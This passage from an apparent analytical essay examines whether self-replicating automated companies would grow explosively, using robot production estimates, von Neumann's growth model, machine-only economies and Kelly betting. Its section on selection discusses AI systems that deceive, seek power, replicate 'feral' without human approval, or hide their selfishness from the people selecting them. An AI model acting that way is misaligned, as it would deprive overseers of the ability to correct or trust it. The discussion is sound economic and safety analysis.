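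Permits could hold up the new factory as well. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that any country that waived them and grew as fast as possible would soon have most of the world's industry. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, similarly expects in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that if one American state refuses the robots, the next will take them. These are reasons to doubt that permits would stop growth worldwide, but they don't help a particular company that needs a factory near its customers.

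Some inputs are scarce too. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, compared world production of robot parts with what each type of robot needs. The tightest constraint was high-precision reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint. Even if robot makers got the whole supply, they could build only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. That is still about 30 times the 2025 output, and Denain and Rivière expect the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand.

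Raw materials could become a problem later. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that using solar panels to raise world energy consumption a hundredfold would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper, roughly three times the estimated total of reserves, known resources and undiscovered deposits. They think better mining or substitutes could make up the difference.

### How fast factories and robots could double

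Published estimates of how long physical copying takes range from months to years, partly because they measure different things. Denain and Rivière looked at how fast robot production grew between 2022 and 2025. Humanoid output doubled every six months but was still only about 16,000 a year, and many buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Output of industrial robot arms, a much older market, took about eight years to double. Their report assumes that people run the factories and mostly leaves out robots that build robots. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if demand is urgent and cost is not a constraint, and usually two years or more in the West.

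MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example in which automated factories can copy themselves in two years. If three quarters of the factories are copying themselves at any given time, the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years.

Binder made the most detailed estimate in an earlier series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He started with US government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He then added the equipment each industry needs, how quickly it wears out, and the robots and computers that would replace the workers. From this he calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could expand if it reinvested everything it made.

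| Estimate | What doubles | Doubling time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière | Yearly output of humanoid robots | 6 months | 2022–2025 trend from a tiny base |
| Denain and Rivière | Yearly output of robot arms | About 8 years | 2022–2025 trend in a mature market |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Number of automated factories | About 2.5 years | A factory can copy itself in 2 years; no delays for permits |
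| *The AI Industrial Explosion* | A fully automated economy | 1.2 years | Round-the-clock staffing; $30,000 robots; all output reinvested |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion* | The same economy | 2.2 years | As above, but people consume part of the output |

Binder accounts for construction delays and more expensive mining and energy, but assumes no new technology beyond the automation. Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he notes that companies without staff need no offices, driver's cabs or payroll systems, so they have less to copy.

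Binder's doubling times apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. In the fastest-growing version, machinery makes up 17 per cent of output, compared with about 1 per cent in the United States today. If growth starts from the present economy, he expects overall production to take several years to double. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he models a separate automated sector that investors could build within the old economy and that reinvests all its output. In this model, more investment makes the sector larger at every stage but doesn't change its long-run growth rate.

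Individual robots could pay for themselves much sooner. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot doing $30-an-hour work around the clock would do so in about six weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume a $100,000 robot and get just under six months. Both calculations use human wages as the price of the robot's work. If robots became common, that price would presumably fall and the payback time would lengthen. This would affect Binder's estimate for the whole economy less, because that estimate depends on what industries have to build, not on the price of robot work.

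Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* worried more about computer chips. One suggested that advanced chip production could become the bottleneck, if not immediately, then after a few doublings. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital such an economy needs, and that a larger chip industry could compensate for slow construction. The reader still doubted that money could expand such a complicated industry so quickly. Binder admitted he hadn't studied the question in detail, so the faster estimates remain uncertain on this point.

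A more general objection concerns Binder's assumption that, apart from mining and energy, twice as many machines make twice as much. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises other forecasts of explosive growth for relying on such knife-edge assumptions. If doubling all the machines raised output by only 87 per cent, for instance, each doubling would take longer than the last. Still, Trammell and Korinek's (2023) review of economic models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, finds it a robust result that self-replicating machines would raise growth dramatically. It seems safer to predict that growth will speed up than that it will reach a doubling every year.

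Even yearly doubling would be slow by the standards of evolution. If each doubling counts as one generation, companies with factories would go through only 20 generations in 20 years. In that time, companies with a 3 per cent advantage would grow from 50 to 64 per cent of the population, even with perfect copying. From the same start, companies that left twice as many successors as their rivals would reach 97 per cent in five years. So blind selection among physical companies could quickly spread a large advantage, such as reinvesting everything, but would barely affect small ones. Companies that exist only as software could have much shorter generations if they found enough servers and customers.

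### Expanding instead of founding copies

A successful automated company might not want descendants. In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist when people could buy every piece of work on the market. He answered that using the market is expensive. A battery maker that hired a new contractor for every task would have to find each one, negotiate a price and worry about its trade secrets. Doing some of this work inside the company is cheaper, but coordinating it gets harder as the company grows. A company should therefore expand until doing one more task itself costs as much as buying it.

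Patel expects automation to make coordination within a company far easier, since copies of the same AI would understand each other almost perfectly. Companies could then grow much larger. He asks why a company would pay another firm's markup if it could create the same staff itself. But he doesn't think one company must absorb the whole economy, since it would still need the market as an outside test of its plans.

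However, automation could also make markets cheaper to use. If software can find a supplier, agree on a contract and check the delivery in seconds, companies have less reason to do everything in-house. Coase's theory doesn't determine which cost would fall further, so Patel's giant companies are possible but don't follow from it.

Under a growth-and-replication objective, the software would have to decide when to open another branch and when to found a separate company. A separate company can usually fail without bankrupting its founder, while a branch can use the parent's money and data more easily. The choice also matters for the prediction claim, because if the best companies mostly expand, there may soon be too few of them for much selection. One early winner could then spread its objective across the economy just by growing, even if that objective would have lost in a longer competition.

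### Who does the selecting

Faithful copying and fast growth don't determine which traits will spread. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour selfish AI systems. He reasoned that AI systems vary, inherit features from earlier ones, and differ in how well they survive and spread. Since evolution usually produces selfish creatures, he expects competition between companies and countries to favour AI that is deceptive and seeks power.

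Boudry and Friederich answer that all of this is also true of dogs, which vary, inherit traits and differ in how many puppies they have. Yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because people stopped aggressive dogs from breeding. On this view, AI systems are domesticated as long as people control their reproduction. GPT-5, for example, exists because OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 produced it by competing in the wild.

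Market competition doesn't have to change this. Boudry and Friederich point out that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers and regulators insist on it. They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has so many uses and even its developers don't fully understand how it works. They also warn that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

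The objection holds only while people do the selecting. Boudry and Friederich say that AI systems copying themselves without supervision would have "gone feral", and that if they competed for resources, the dangers Hendrycks describes could become real. They add that intelligent systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection, but this would not put people back in charge.

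A company that founds other companies without human approval is feral in this sense, however carefully people designed the first one. People could keep control by approving every new company, but they would still be deciding which companies should exist and for what purpose. According to the design claim, that should be unnecessary.

Domestication is also less of an obstacle to the prediction claim than it might seem. If investors always fund whichever company grew fastest, they select for growth, much as dog breeders select for floppy ears. This can happen even if the companies have no instinct for survival and people stay in control.

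Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that understands how people are selecting it and hides its selfishness. They call this scenario close to circular, because the AI would have to be selfish before it had a reason to hide anything. That argument doesn't help with the growth-and-replication objective, because people would give the company a reason to hide things by telling it to copy itself. Honest answers might lead them to refuse the next copy.

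## An economy in which companies buy only from each other

An automated company that copies itself needs someone to buy what the copies make. Most people live on wages, so automating all work seems to leave companies without customers. Even wealthy people could hardly buy enough to keep up with factories that double their output every year. One reader asked "who is buying a car every other day?" in response to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's estimate of how fast such factories could multiply.

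Another reader compared the situation to the video game Factorio, in which the player lands on an alien planet and builds larger and larger automated factories. The factories use what they make, so they can keep doubling whether or not the planet's animals want anything from them. Economists have long known that an economy like this is possible in theory. It is less clear why anyone would build one, or how today's economy could turn into one without collapsing on the way.

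### Goods made from goods

*A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945) describes an economy that expands by using its own products. The mathematician John von Neumann first presented the model at Princeton in 1932, well before he worked on self-reproducing machines. The economist Richard Goodwin read it a few years later and dismissed it as mathematical ingenuity. He eventually called this the greatest intellectual mistake of his career, according to HET Website's *Von Neumann System*.

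The model has a fixed list of goods and a fixed list of processes. In one period, a process turns certain amounts of some goods into certain amounts of others, and doubling the inputs doubles the outputs. A one-year-old machine counts as a different good from a new one, so the processes account for wear and tear. Von Neumann also assumed that labour and natural resources never run short. Workers consume only what they need to live, and everything else goes back into production.

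The unknowns are how heavily the economy uses each process, what each good costs, how fast the economy grows and what rate of interest it pays. Two rules connect them:

growth factor × amount of each good used up ≤ amount of that good produced

interest factor × cost of each process's inputs ≥ value of that process's output

A factor of 1.25 means 25 per cent per period. Under the first rule, next period's factories can't use more of a good than this period's factories made. If some of a good is left over, its price is zero. Under the second rule, no process can earn more than the interest rate, because competition removes any extra profit. If a process earns less, nobody uses it.

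Von Neumann proved that these rules always have a solution, and that the growth factor and the interest factor are equal. He also proved that this growth factor is the highest the technology allows under balanced growth, in which every part of the economy grows at the same rate. The proof is closely related to his work on game theory. HET Website describes it as a game in which a producer maximizes growth and competition minimizes profit.

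In this economy, growth replaces a separate choice of goals. Nobody has to decide whether steel matters more than copper, or which of two ways of making steel to use. The fastest balanced growth determines which processes the economy uses and in what proportions, except when two combinations are equally good. Ordinary competition for profit is enough to produce this result, so nobody needs to solve the equations.

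The drawback of this result is that a good has value only if it helps to make other goods. No recipe uses a park bench, so a bench is worth nothing and nobody makes one. *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* (Peskin, 2019) points out that the model doesn't distinguish between producers and consumers. Food has a price because workers eat it, much as machine oil has a price because machines need it. If robots replace the workers, food drops out of the recipes too, and its price falls to zero even if people are hungry.

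### Steel and mining robots

Alexander imagined a two-company economy of this kind in his Slate Star Codex post. One company buys steel and makes mining robots, while the other buys mining robots and makes steel. Each accepts either money or the other's product, so they could in theory keep trading until they had covered the universe with steel and robots.

He gave no numbers, but we can add some. Suppose making a robot takes 2 units of steel, and mining a unit of steel wears out 0.32 robots. One robot can then mine 3.125 units of steel before it wears out, which is enough to make 1.5625 new robots. This cycle takes two periods, so the economy grows by 25 per cent in each period, since 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.5625.

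For both products to grow steadily, the economy needs 2 robots for every 5 units of steel:

| Period | Robots | Units of steel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 500 |
| 1 | 250 | 625 |
| 2 | 313 | 781 |
| 10 | 1,863 | 4,657 |

If the companies start with different proportions, the economy swings between too much steel and too many robots, but it grows just as fast on average.

At a price of 2.5 units of steel per robot, both companies earn a return of 25 per cent. The robot maker spends 2 units of steel on each robot and sells it for 2.5. The steel company uses up 0.32 robots, worth 0.8 units of steel, to produce 1 unit. The interest rate equals the growth rate, as von Neumann proved. An older mining method that wears out 0.4 robots per unit of steel would cost as much as it produced, so the steel company would abandon it without being told to.

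Binder's estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* is essentially the same calculation for 398 American industries instead of two. In his fastest-growing economy, construction rises from its present 4.7 per cent of output to 19.5 per cent, and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent. Together with machinery, metal products, vehicles and electronics, they rise from about 10 per cent of output to about 62 per cent. Robot manufacturing accounts for only 1.4 per cent and data centres for 0.5 per cent. Binder warns against taking these shares too literally, because prices would change as the economy reorganised.

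### How much people can take out

A closed machine economy can open up enough to supply people and still grow. Suppose people take 10 per cent of all the steel and robots, perhaps for houses and household help. After the first period, they get 25 of the 250 robots and 62.5 of the 625 units of steel. The companies keep 225 robots and 562.5 units of steel, so the economy has grown by 12.5 per cent instead of 25.

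It may seem odd that taking a tenth of output cuts growth in half. But most of the output only replaces what the companies used up, and the 10 per cent is half of the profit. HET Website's *Von Neumann System with Consumption* derives the general rule from a version of the model that Michio Morishima published in 1960:

growth rate = interest rate × share of profit that owners save

With an interest rate of 25 per cent and half the profit saved, growth is 12.5 per cent. The table shows what happens at other rates of consumption when the economy starts with steel and robots worth 1,000 units of steel.

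| Share of output people take | Growth per period | What people get in period 1 | What people get in period 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 18.75% | 62.5 | about 1,640 |
| 10% | 12.5% | 125 | about 1,170 |
| 20% | 0% | 250 | 250 |

People who take 5 per cent get less at first than people who take 10 per cent, but from the fourteenth period on they get more. So growth can be a very good way to serve people, as long as they eventually collect. Companies instructed only to grow never have a reason to start paying out.

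An economy with the same factories could instead aim to produce what people buy. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, considers such an economy, which uses no human labour, even in management. He measures this production by adding up everything people consume, with each good weighted by its market price. Goods that consumers never buy separately, such as engines, have no market price of their own, so he gives them "shadow prices" that reflect how much they contribute to the goods people do buy.

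McAllester takes this idea from the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich, who showed that a central plan and a market of profit-seeking companies can produce the same result. Production is optimal when every process in use breaks even at the shadow prices and no unused process would make a profit. In such an economy, a steel-and-robots loop that never led to anything people wanted would be worthless, however fast it grew.

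McAllester compares buying things to voting on what the economy should produce. He acknowledges that rich people get more votes, and suggests that market prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. So under his proposal, people still set the economy's goals through what they buy, and they need an income to do that.

### Machines as consumers

Economists would ordinarily call the spending on steel and robots investment, and would expect somebody to consume something in the end. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, drops this distinction between investment and consumption. He imagines a visitor from another galaxy who sees people constantly checking little black boxes and can't tell whether the people control the boxes or the other way round. The visitor would probably conclude that two kinds of moderately intelligent beings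 live on Earth and depend on each other.

In Korinek's framework, humans and machines are both entities that absorb resources and supply work. They use the resources to maintain themselves, improve themselves or multiply. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he told the Darden School of Business, where he teaches, "but the basic economic function is the same." In slightly simplified form, his model is:

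resources humans absorb + resources machines absorb = F(human work, machine work, T)

F is total output, and T stands for things that nobody can make more of, such as land. From this, Korinek gets what he calls an absorption frontier, which contains all the combinations of human and machine populations that the economy can sustain. Machines that aren't very productive compete with people for resources, but if machines are productive enough, having more of them helps support more people.

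The economy's position on this frontier depends on who controls the resources. Machines could gain resources legally, because they start with property, work more productively or are more willing to delay spending. They could also gain them through superior bargaining or force. Korinek notes that absorbing resources doesn't require consciousness or a soul, and gives computer viruses as an example. At the extreme, the economy could have no people in it.

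This result concerns only whether a machine-only economy is feasible. Korinek doesn't estimate how likely one is, and no mechanism in the slides necessarily removes people. The danger he identifies is that machines could outbid people for scarce land or energy (T), and the human population could then fall as its income drops below subsistence. He suggests countering this with policies that pay people a subsistence income, reserve some property for humans, and steer technology in a better direction.

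In the Darden School of Business interview, he also argues that companies like Google and Facebook already behave somewhat like these machine entities. They absorb more and more resources, including $20 billion of server farms in 2018, and he estimates that their part of the economy had grown at double-digit rates for a decade. This is weak evidence for a separate machine economy, because these companies earned much of their money by helping other businesses advertise to people.

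### When machines build machines

Trammell and Korinek use a more conventional model to work out what machines that replicate would do to growth. In the simplest case, machines and people are perfect substitutes:

output = A × machines + B × workers

A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and B is a worker's output in the same units. If A is 0.5, for example, and a tenth of all machines wear out each year, the stock of machines can grow by 40 per cent a year without any new inventions. If half of the machines' output goes to other purposes, the stock grows by 15 per cent. If A rises, growth speeds up, so the number of machines might double in the first year and triple in the second.

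Workers' share of output can become very small even if their wages don't fall. Suppose machines produce 40 per cent of output at the start and workers produce the rest. If machine output grows 40 per cent a year while workers' output and pay stay the same, workers' share falls to about 5 per cent after ten years. The economic chapter *We Won't be Missed* reaches a similar result for an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Growth in that economy comes from adding computing power, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

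This kind of growth doesn't require full automation of consumer goods. Trammell and Korinek also describe a case in which machines can build machines with little human help, while haircuts and childcare still depend on people. The machine-building part of the economy can then expand quickly while consumption grows much more slowly. Trammell argues in a separate essay that once robots replicate themselves, either GDP or prosperity could explode without the other.

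Growth in these models is less dramatic once land matters. If landowners always receive 5 per cent of income and the rest goes to things that machines can reproduce, growth eventually stops unless technology keeps improving. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year, long-run growth is 20 per cent a year, compared with about 1.5 per cent if reproducible capital receives only a third of income. A resource that nothing can replace would limit growth more severely, and its owners would end up receiving nearly all income.

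Trammell and Korinek don't expect such a hard limit soon. They point out that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the ground. But an economy whose energy use doubled every year would close that gap in a little more than 12 years. Von Neumann's assumption of unlimited natural resources could therefore be reasonable for a while and then fail quite suddenly.

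### Owners who spend and owners who don't

People could share in this growth if they owned the companies. But people who live off their investments spend some of the returns, while an owner that never consumes can reinvest everything. That owner might be a company that owns its own shares, or an automated fund with no human beneficiaries. Pueyo expects competition to favour companies that pay households nothing, and for the same reason it would favour owners that consume nothing.

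Suppose some human owners consume 5 per cent of their wealth each period, while all other owners earn the same return and reinvest everything. The ratio of the human owners' wealth to the others' wealth then falls by 5 per cent each period. After 50 periods, the ratio is about 7.7 per cent of its initial value (0.95^50 ≈ 0.077). If the human owners started with a small share of total wealth, that share also falls to about 7.7 per cent of its initial value.

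The result looks different if people start with nearly everything:

| Human share of all wealth at the start | After 50 periods | After 100 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| 50% | 7% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 41% | 5% |
| 99% | 88% | 37% |

If owners that never consume started with only 1 per cent of wealth, people would still own most of the economy after 50 periods. If the periods were long, people would have plenty of time to notice the trend and tax those owners, or forbid companies to own themselves, but the periods might be short. In an example from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, two countries start at equal size. One reinvests everything and grows at a continuous rate of 80 per cent a year, while the other consumes half of what it could reinvest. After two years, the first country produces about twice as much as the second.

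A falling share doesn't necessarily make anyone poor. In the steel-and-robots economy, people who consume 5 per cent of their wealth each period still end it 18.75 per cent richer. After 50 periods, they are more than 5,000 times as rich as at the start. Owners that consume nothing are about 70,000 times as rich, but the gap hardly matters to someone who only wants another robot, because robots have become plentiful.

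Falling behind the richest owners matters much more to people who want land. If the price of land rises as fast as the fortunes of the richest owners, the people who became 5,000 times richer can afford only about 7.7 per cent as much land as before. Pueyo uses this kind of reasoning against Nick Bostrom's suggestion that even a minute share of an astronomically large economy would make people rich. If food still depends on scarce resources, its price could rise so much that a minute share of income buys a minute amount of food. He mentions recent famines in which a role was played by biofuels, which compete with food for crops and land. The ownership result is therefore most worrying for things that machines can't make more of.

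### Demand could collapse first

All these models start with machines that already supply one another. Today's companies mostly depend, directly or indirectly, on people who spend their wages. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas illustrates this dependence with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When machines take over the fishing, the workers can move to the coconut groves, but once machines take over the coconuts too, the workers have no wages to spend. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200 in total.

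Imas turns this into a model in which companies produce only what people want to buy. Out of each extra dollar of income, workers spend 90 cents and owners 20 cents. Workers receive 60 per cent of income at first, so people on average spend 62 cents of each extra dollar. There is also a basic level of consumption, worth 38, that doesn't depend on income. Total output is then:

38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100

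Automation cuts workers' share of income to 5 per cent, and average spending out of an extra dollar falls to 23.5 cents. Lower prices raise basic consumption slightly, from 38 to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output becomes:

40 / (1 − 0.235) = 52

The economy shrinks by nearly 48 per cent, even though it could produce far more than before. This result depends on nobody investing the money that owners don't spend. Imas also tries a version with investment, in which companies would have to invest more than half of output to keep it at 100. He thinks they wouldn't find enough profitable projects, so output falls to about 37.

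He doubts this will happen. Automation will probably be gradual, rich people tend to find new things to want, and governments would presumably step in before the economy shrank that far. He recommends a public investment fund that pays dividends to everyone, which would keep people spending even without wages.

An island owner who builds a coconut harvester to sell coconuts stops when nobody buys them. A company with the growth-and-replication objective would instead build machines to build more machines. It might invest all its output, as companies do in von Neumann's model, and run out of projects only when it ran short of resources. Imas's collapse is therefore a serious objection to a machine economy that seeks profits for human owners whose wants are satisfied, but a much weaker one to a closed machine economy that is already running.

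Moving to such an economy could still be difficult. Coconut harvesters can't build more coconut harvesters, and many of today's factories make things that only people use. If consumers suddenly stopped spending, carmakers could go bankrupt before they found new customers, which could bankrupt their steel suppliers too.

While automation is incomplete, workers' savings finance part of it. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when the machine economy can do without these savings. They define "breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of machines and AI can finance all further automation.

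Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose continued automation costs 25 a year. Workers earn 60 and save a tenth of it, while the owners of machines earn 40 and save half:

| | Workers' income | Machine income | Total savings | Savings from machine income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | 26 | 20 |
| Wages fall too early | 40 | 40 | 24 | 20 |
| Breakaway | 20 | 70 | 37 | 35 |

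At the start, automation can continue only because workers save. If it destroys wages before machine income has grown, total savings fall below 25 and automation has to slow down. In the last row, machine income alone is enough to keep automation going, even though the economy is smaller than at the start. Edhan and Hellman prove a similar, more general result: automation can bring breakaway closer while reducing output, if it shifts enough income to owners who save more.

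Imas describes an earlier model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which the process fails. Young people save for retirement out of their wages, and these savings pay for the economy's machinery. As old software replaces programmers, wages fall and people save less. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 per cent, then drops to 4.2 per cent below its starting level. With a much higher savings rate, people are permanently better off. These models suggest that automating faster isn't always the quickest way to reach a closed machine economy, though they don't rule one out.

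### Would anyone build the loop?

Alexander expected loops to arise only by accident, because the first companies have to sell to people. A very rich person could pay for a self-sufficient loop of steel and robots, but Alexander couldn't see why anyone would want to.

Alexander's example of an accident is two pricing programs that reacted to each other until a book on fly genetics cost more than $20 million. That loop involved only prices, whereas a self-sustaining loop of factories would need mines, power stations and chip plants that happened to supply each other with everything they needed. Alexander says he can't judge how likely this is, but that one such loop might be enough.

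Alexander also considers a slower kind of accident. A hundred layers of companies might separate a mine from the people it ultimately serves, and the companies in each layer might pursue something slightly different from what the next layer needs. If each layer lost just 1 per cent of the original purpose, only about 37 per cent would remain at the end. Alexander mentions plans to put floating platforms in the Atlantic, halfway between New York and London, so that traders could profit from tiny delays in market information, and he wasn't sure which human need this would serve.

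Some people might build a loop on purpose. In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader suggested that rival countries or companies could use unlimited industrial growth for an arms race, or to remake the world according to an ideology. The person who had asked about the cars replied that these were very specific scenarios, not the normal continuation of today's economy. That seems fair, though arms races are not unusual.

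A closed machine economy might also develop without anyone building a separate loop. Steel companies already buy machines, and machine makers already buy steel. The present economy is open because people consume much of what it produces. If more of it gradually comes to belong to owners who don't consume, the share that people consume shrinks, and the existing trade between companies makes up more of the economy. Alexander's argument about the first companies is correct in this case, but we can't infer from it whom their successors will serve a century later.

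### A fixed list of goods

Von Neumann's model assumes that every good and process the economy will ever use is already known. Binder makes much the same assumption. The assumption is useful for working out how fast existing factories could multiply, but real companies also have to decide how much to spend on inventing things.

Suppose a better drill would halve the wear on mining robots in the steel-and-robots economy, from 0.32 per unit of steel to 0.16, and raise growth from 25 to about 77 per cent per period. Developing it would take 10 per cent of output for ten periods. Growth would fall to 12.5 per cent per period during that time, leaving the economy far behind one that did no research. If the drill worked, the economy would catch up in a little over three periods and then pull ahead.

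If the drill didn't work, the economy would be about 65 per cent smaller than it could have been, and would stay behind. Nobody has built the drill yet, so no table of existing recipes contains its chance of success. The software would have to estimate that chance and decide how much growth to risk on it. It couldn't make that decision with the equations for choosing between steel and robots.

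## What the instruction to grow and replicate leaves undecided

Even if the software had the exact probability that the new drill would work, the instruction to grow and replicate wouldn't determine whether it should pay for the research. Somebody would first have to specify what should grow, by when, and how much risk of ruin is acceptable. The design claim depends on the instruction being complete enough to direct a company, and the easiest way to test that is to try to write the instruction down.

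### What should grow?

Suppose an automated battery company has £100 million in cash and is considering five ways to spend it. It could buy a debt-free wholesaler that resells other makers' batteries. It could borrow another £200 million and buy land worth £300 million. Or it could build a second factory, develop a new battery chemistry, or found 20 small companies that run its software in rented workshops. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

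| Use of the £100 million | Yearly revenue | Assets in the accounts | Market value | Battery capacity | Companies founded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the wholesaler | +£400m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy land with a loan | +£10m | +£200m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build a second factory | +£120m | 0 | −£10m | +50% | 0 |
| Develop a new chemistry | 0 | −£100m | +£60m | 0 | 0 |
| Found 20 small companies | +£40m | 0 | −£30m | +10% | 20 |

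A different option comes first on each measure. The wholesaler adds the most revenue, because revenue includes the full price of every battery it sells, however small the margin. Borrowing adds the most assets. Accountants usually treat research as a cost, so the new chemistry makes the company look £100 million smaller in its accounts, although investors would pay £60 million more for the company. The second factory adds the most capacity, but in a crowded market it is worth less than it cost to build.

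The company could combine the measures into one score, but then somebody would have to decide how much market value to give up for one more copy. Von Neumann's model avoids this problem only because every part of his economy grows at the same rate, so it doesn't matter which part you measure.

The prediction that competition favours growth also needs a definition of growth. An economy of three giant companies and an economy of three million small copies could both confirm the prediction, but life in the two would be very different.

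### What counts as a copy?

A company told to found more companies like itself might do so fastest by registering 10,000 of them, each with the same charter and £1 in the bank. To rule this out, the instruction would need to set a minimum size and some test of whether a company is actually doing business. It would also need to say how similar the copies must be. A strict rule would prevent a battery company from founding one that makes scooters, even if scooters would earn more, while a loose rule might let a descendant drop the objective to grow and replicate and still count as a copy.

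A company must also decide whether to fund a copy that will compete with it. Suppose the parent makes a profit of £10 million a year in its region. A copy in the same region would cost £50 million and make a profit of £6 million a year, but it would take customers from the parent, whose profit would fall to £6 million.

If only the copy's own profit counts, the investment returns 12 per cent. But the combined profit of parent and copy rises only from £10 million to £12 million, a return of 4 per cent. A parent that counts only its own profit should refuse, and one that counts copies should go ahead. The answer can also depend on what rivals do. If another battery maker is about to take the same customers anyway, the parent's profit will fall with or without the copy, so the copy returns 12 per cent on the combined measure too.

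Human investors already face a version of this problem. Hart and Zingales (2017) point out in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that people who own shares in many companies care about the total value of those companies, not the value of any one. If managers respond to this, companies avoid some coordination failures, but they may also be able to exploit their joint monopoly power without making an agreement. A family of automated companies with a combined target would have the same reason to keep battery prices high. If each company had its own target, they would undercut each other and some would probably fail. Customers would be better off with separate targets, at least until too few companies were left to compete.

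### Growing while losing value

A company can grow every year and still waste its investors' money. Suppose it keeps £100 of profit and buys a machine that earns £6 a year for ever. If investors can get 9 per cent elsewhere at the same risk, they need only about £67 to earn the same £6 a year (6/0.09 ≈ 67), so the machine is worth about £33 less than the company paid for it.

Reinvesting the £6 makes things worse. The table shows what happens if the company reinvests all its profits for a number of years and then starts paying them out. It includes a company that earns 12 per cent for comparison.

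| Years before payouts start | Capital by then, at 6% | Value to investors today | Capital by then, at 12% | Value to investors today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100 | £67 | £100 | £133 |
| 10 | £179 | £50 | £311 | £175 |
| 25 | £429 | £33 | £1,700 | £263 |
| 50 | £1,842 | £17 | £28,900 | £518 |

Both companies obey an instruction to grow. After 50 years, the first has more than 18 times its starting capital, but its investors would have been much better off putting the original £100 elsewhere at 9 per cent. Growth adds value only if the company earns more than that rate.

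A 9 per cent return could matter even to a company with no human investors, because its software could buy shares in other companies. If those shares earn 9 per cent, they make more money than the machine does. The company would then grow by turning into an investment fund, without making more batteries or founding copies of itself. If its target were battery capacity, it would buy the machine instead.

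This also complicates the argument from economic selection. A company that reinvests at 6 per cent grows faster than a similar one that pays out all its earnings, so competition could favour it even though it destroys value. In Marris's theory, the threat of takeover would normally limit such growth, but not if the company owns all its own shares.

### How much to risk

Most ways of growing can fail. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much a gambler should stake on a series of favourable bets when tips arrive over a private wire that sometimes transmits them incorrectly.

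Suppose the tips are right 60 per cent of the time and each bet pays even money, so the gambler wins or loses the amount staked. If he stakes everything each round, he has a 0.6 probability of doubling his money, so his expected wealth rises by 20 per cent per round. But his chance of surviving ten rounds is only 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent. On average he ends up with 6.2 times his starting wealth, because he has 1,024 times as much in the few cases where he wins every bet and nothing in the rest.

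Kelly suggested that the gambler always stake the same fraction f of his wealth. Each win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f, and each loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many rounds, he wins about 60 per cent of the time, so his wealth typically grows each round by a factor of:

(1 + f)^0.6 × (1 − f)^0.4

This is highest when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2.

| Share of wealth staked | Growth of expected wealth per round | Typical growth per round |
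|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 100% | 20% | −100% |

A gambler who stakes 40 per cent has twice the expected growth of one who stakes 20 per cent, but typically loses money. The gap between expected and typical results widens over time. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2016) calculate that someone who starts with $25 and stakes 20 per cent on each of 300 flips has an expected final balance of $3,220,637 but a median of $10,504.

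They also had 61 people, mostly finance students and young professionals, play the game for half an hour with real money. The players knew that heads would come up 60 per cent of the time, yet 28 per cent of them went bust. Eighteen bet everything on a single flip at some point. Software with a rule for how much to stake could easily avoid these mistakes, but "grow" could mean either of the last two columns of the table.

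A gambler who follows Kelly's rule will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who always stakes a different fraction, and stay ahead, so the rule may look like the natural choice. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, adds that the rule maximises the median result and minimises the time to reach very large goals. He also lists drawbacks, such as extremely large bets when a short-term opportunity looks very favourable.

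The economist Paul Samuelson was the best-known critic of the Kelly rule. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), he attacked the idea that maximising typical growth is also the best or nearly the best way to get what an investor values in the long run. In a piece reprinted as *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (2011), he conceded that someone who follows the rule will almost certainly end up richer than he would, but said he was acting on his own taste for risk. A person who would be miserable in poverty and only slightly happier with a second fortune should bet less than the rule recommends.

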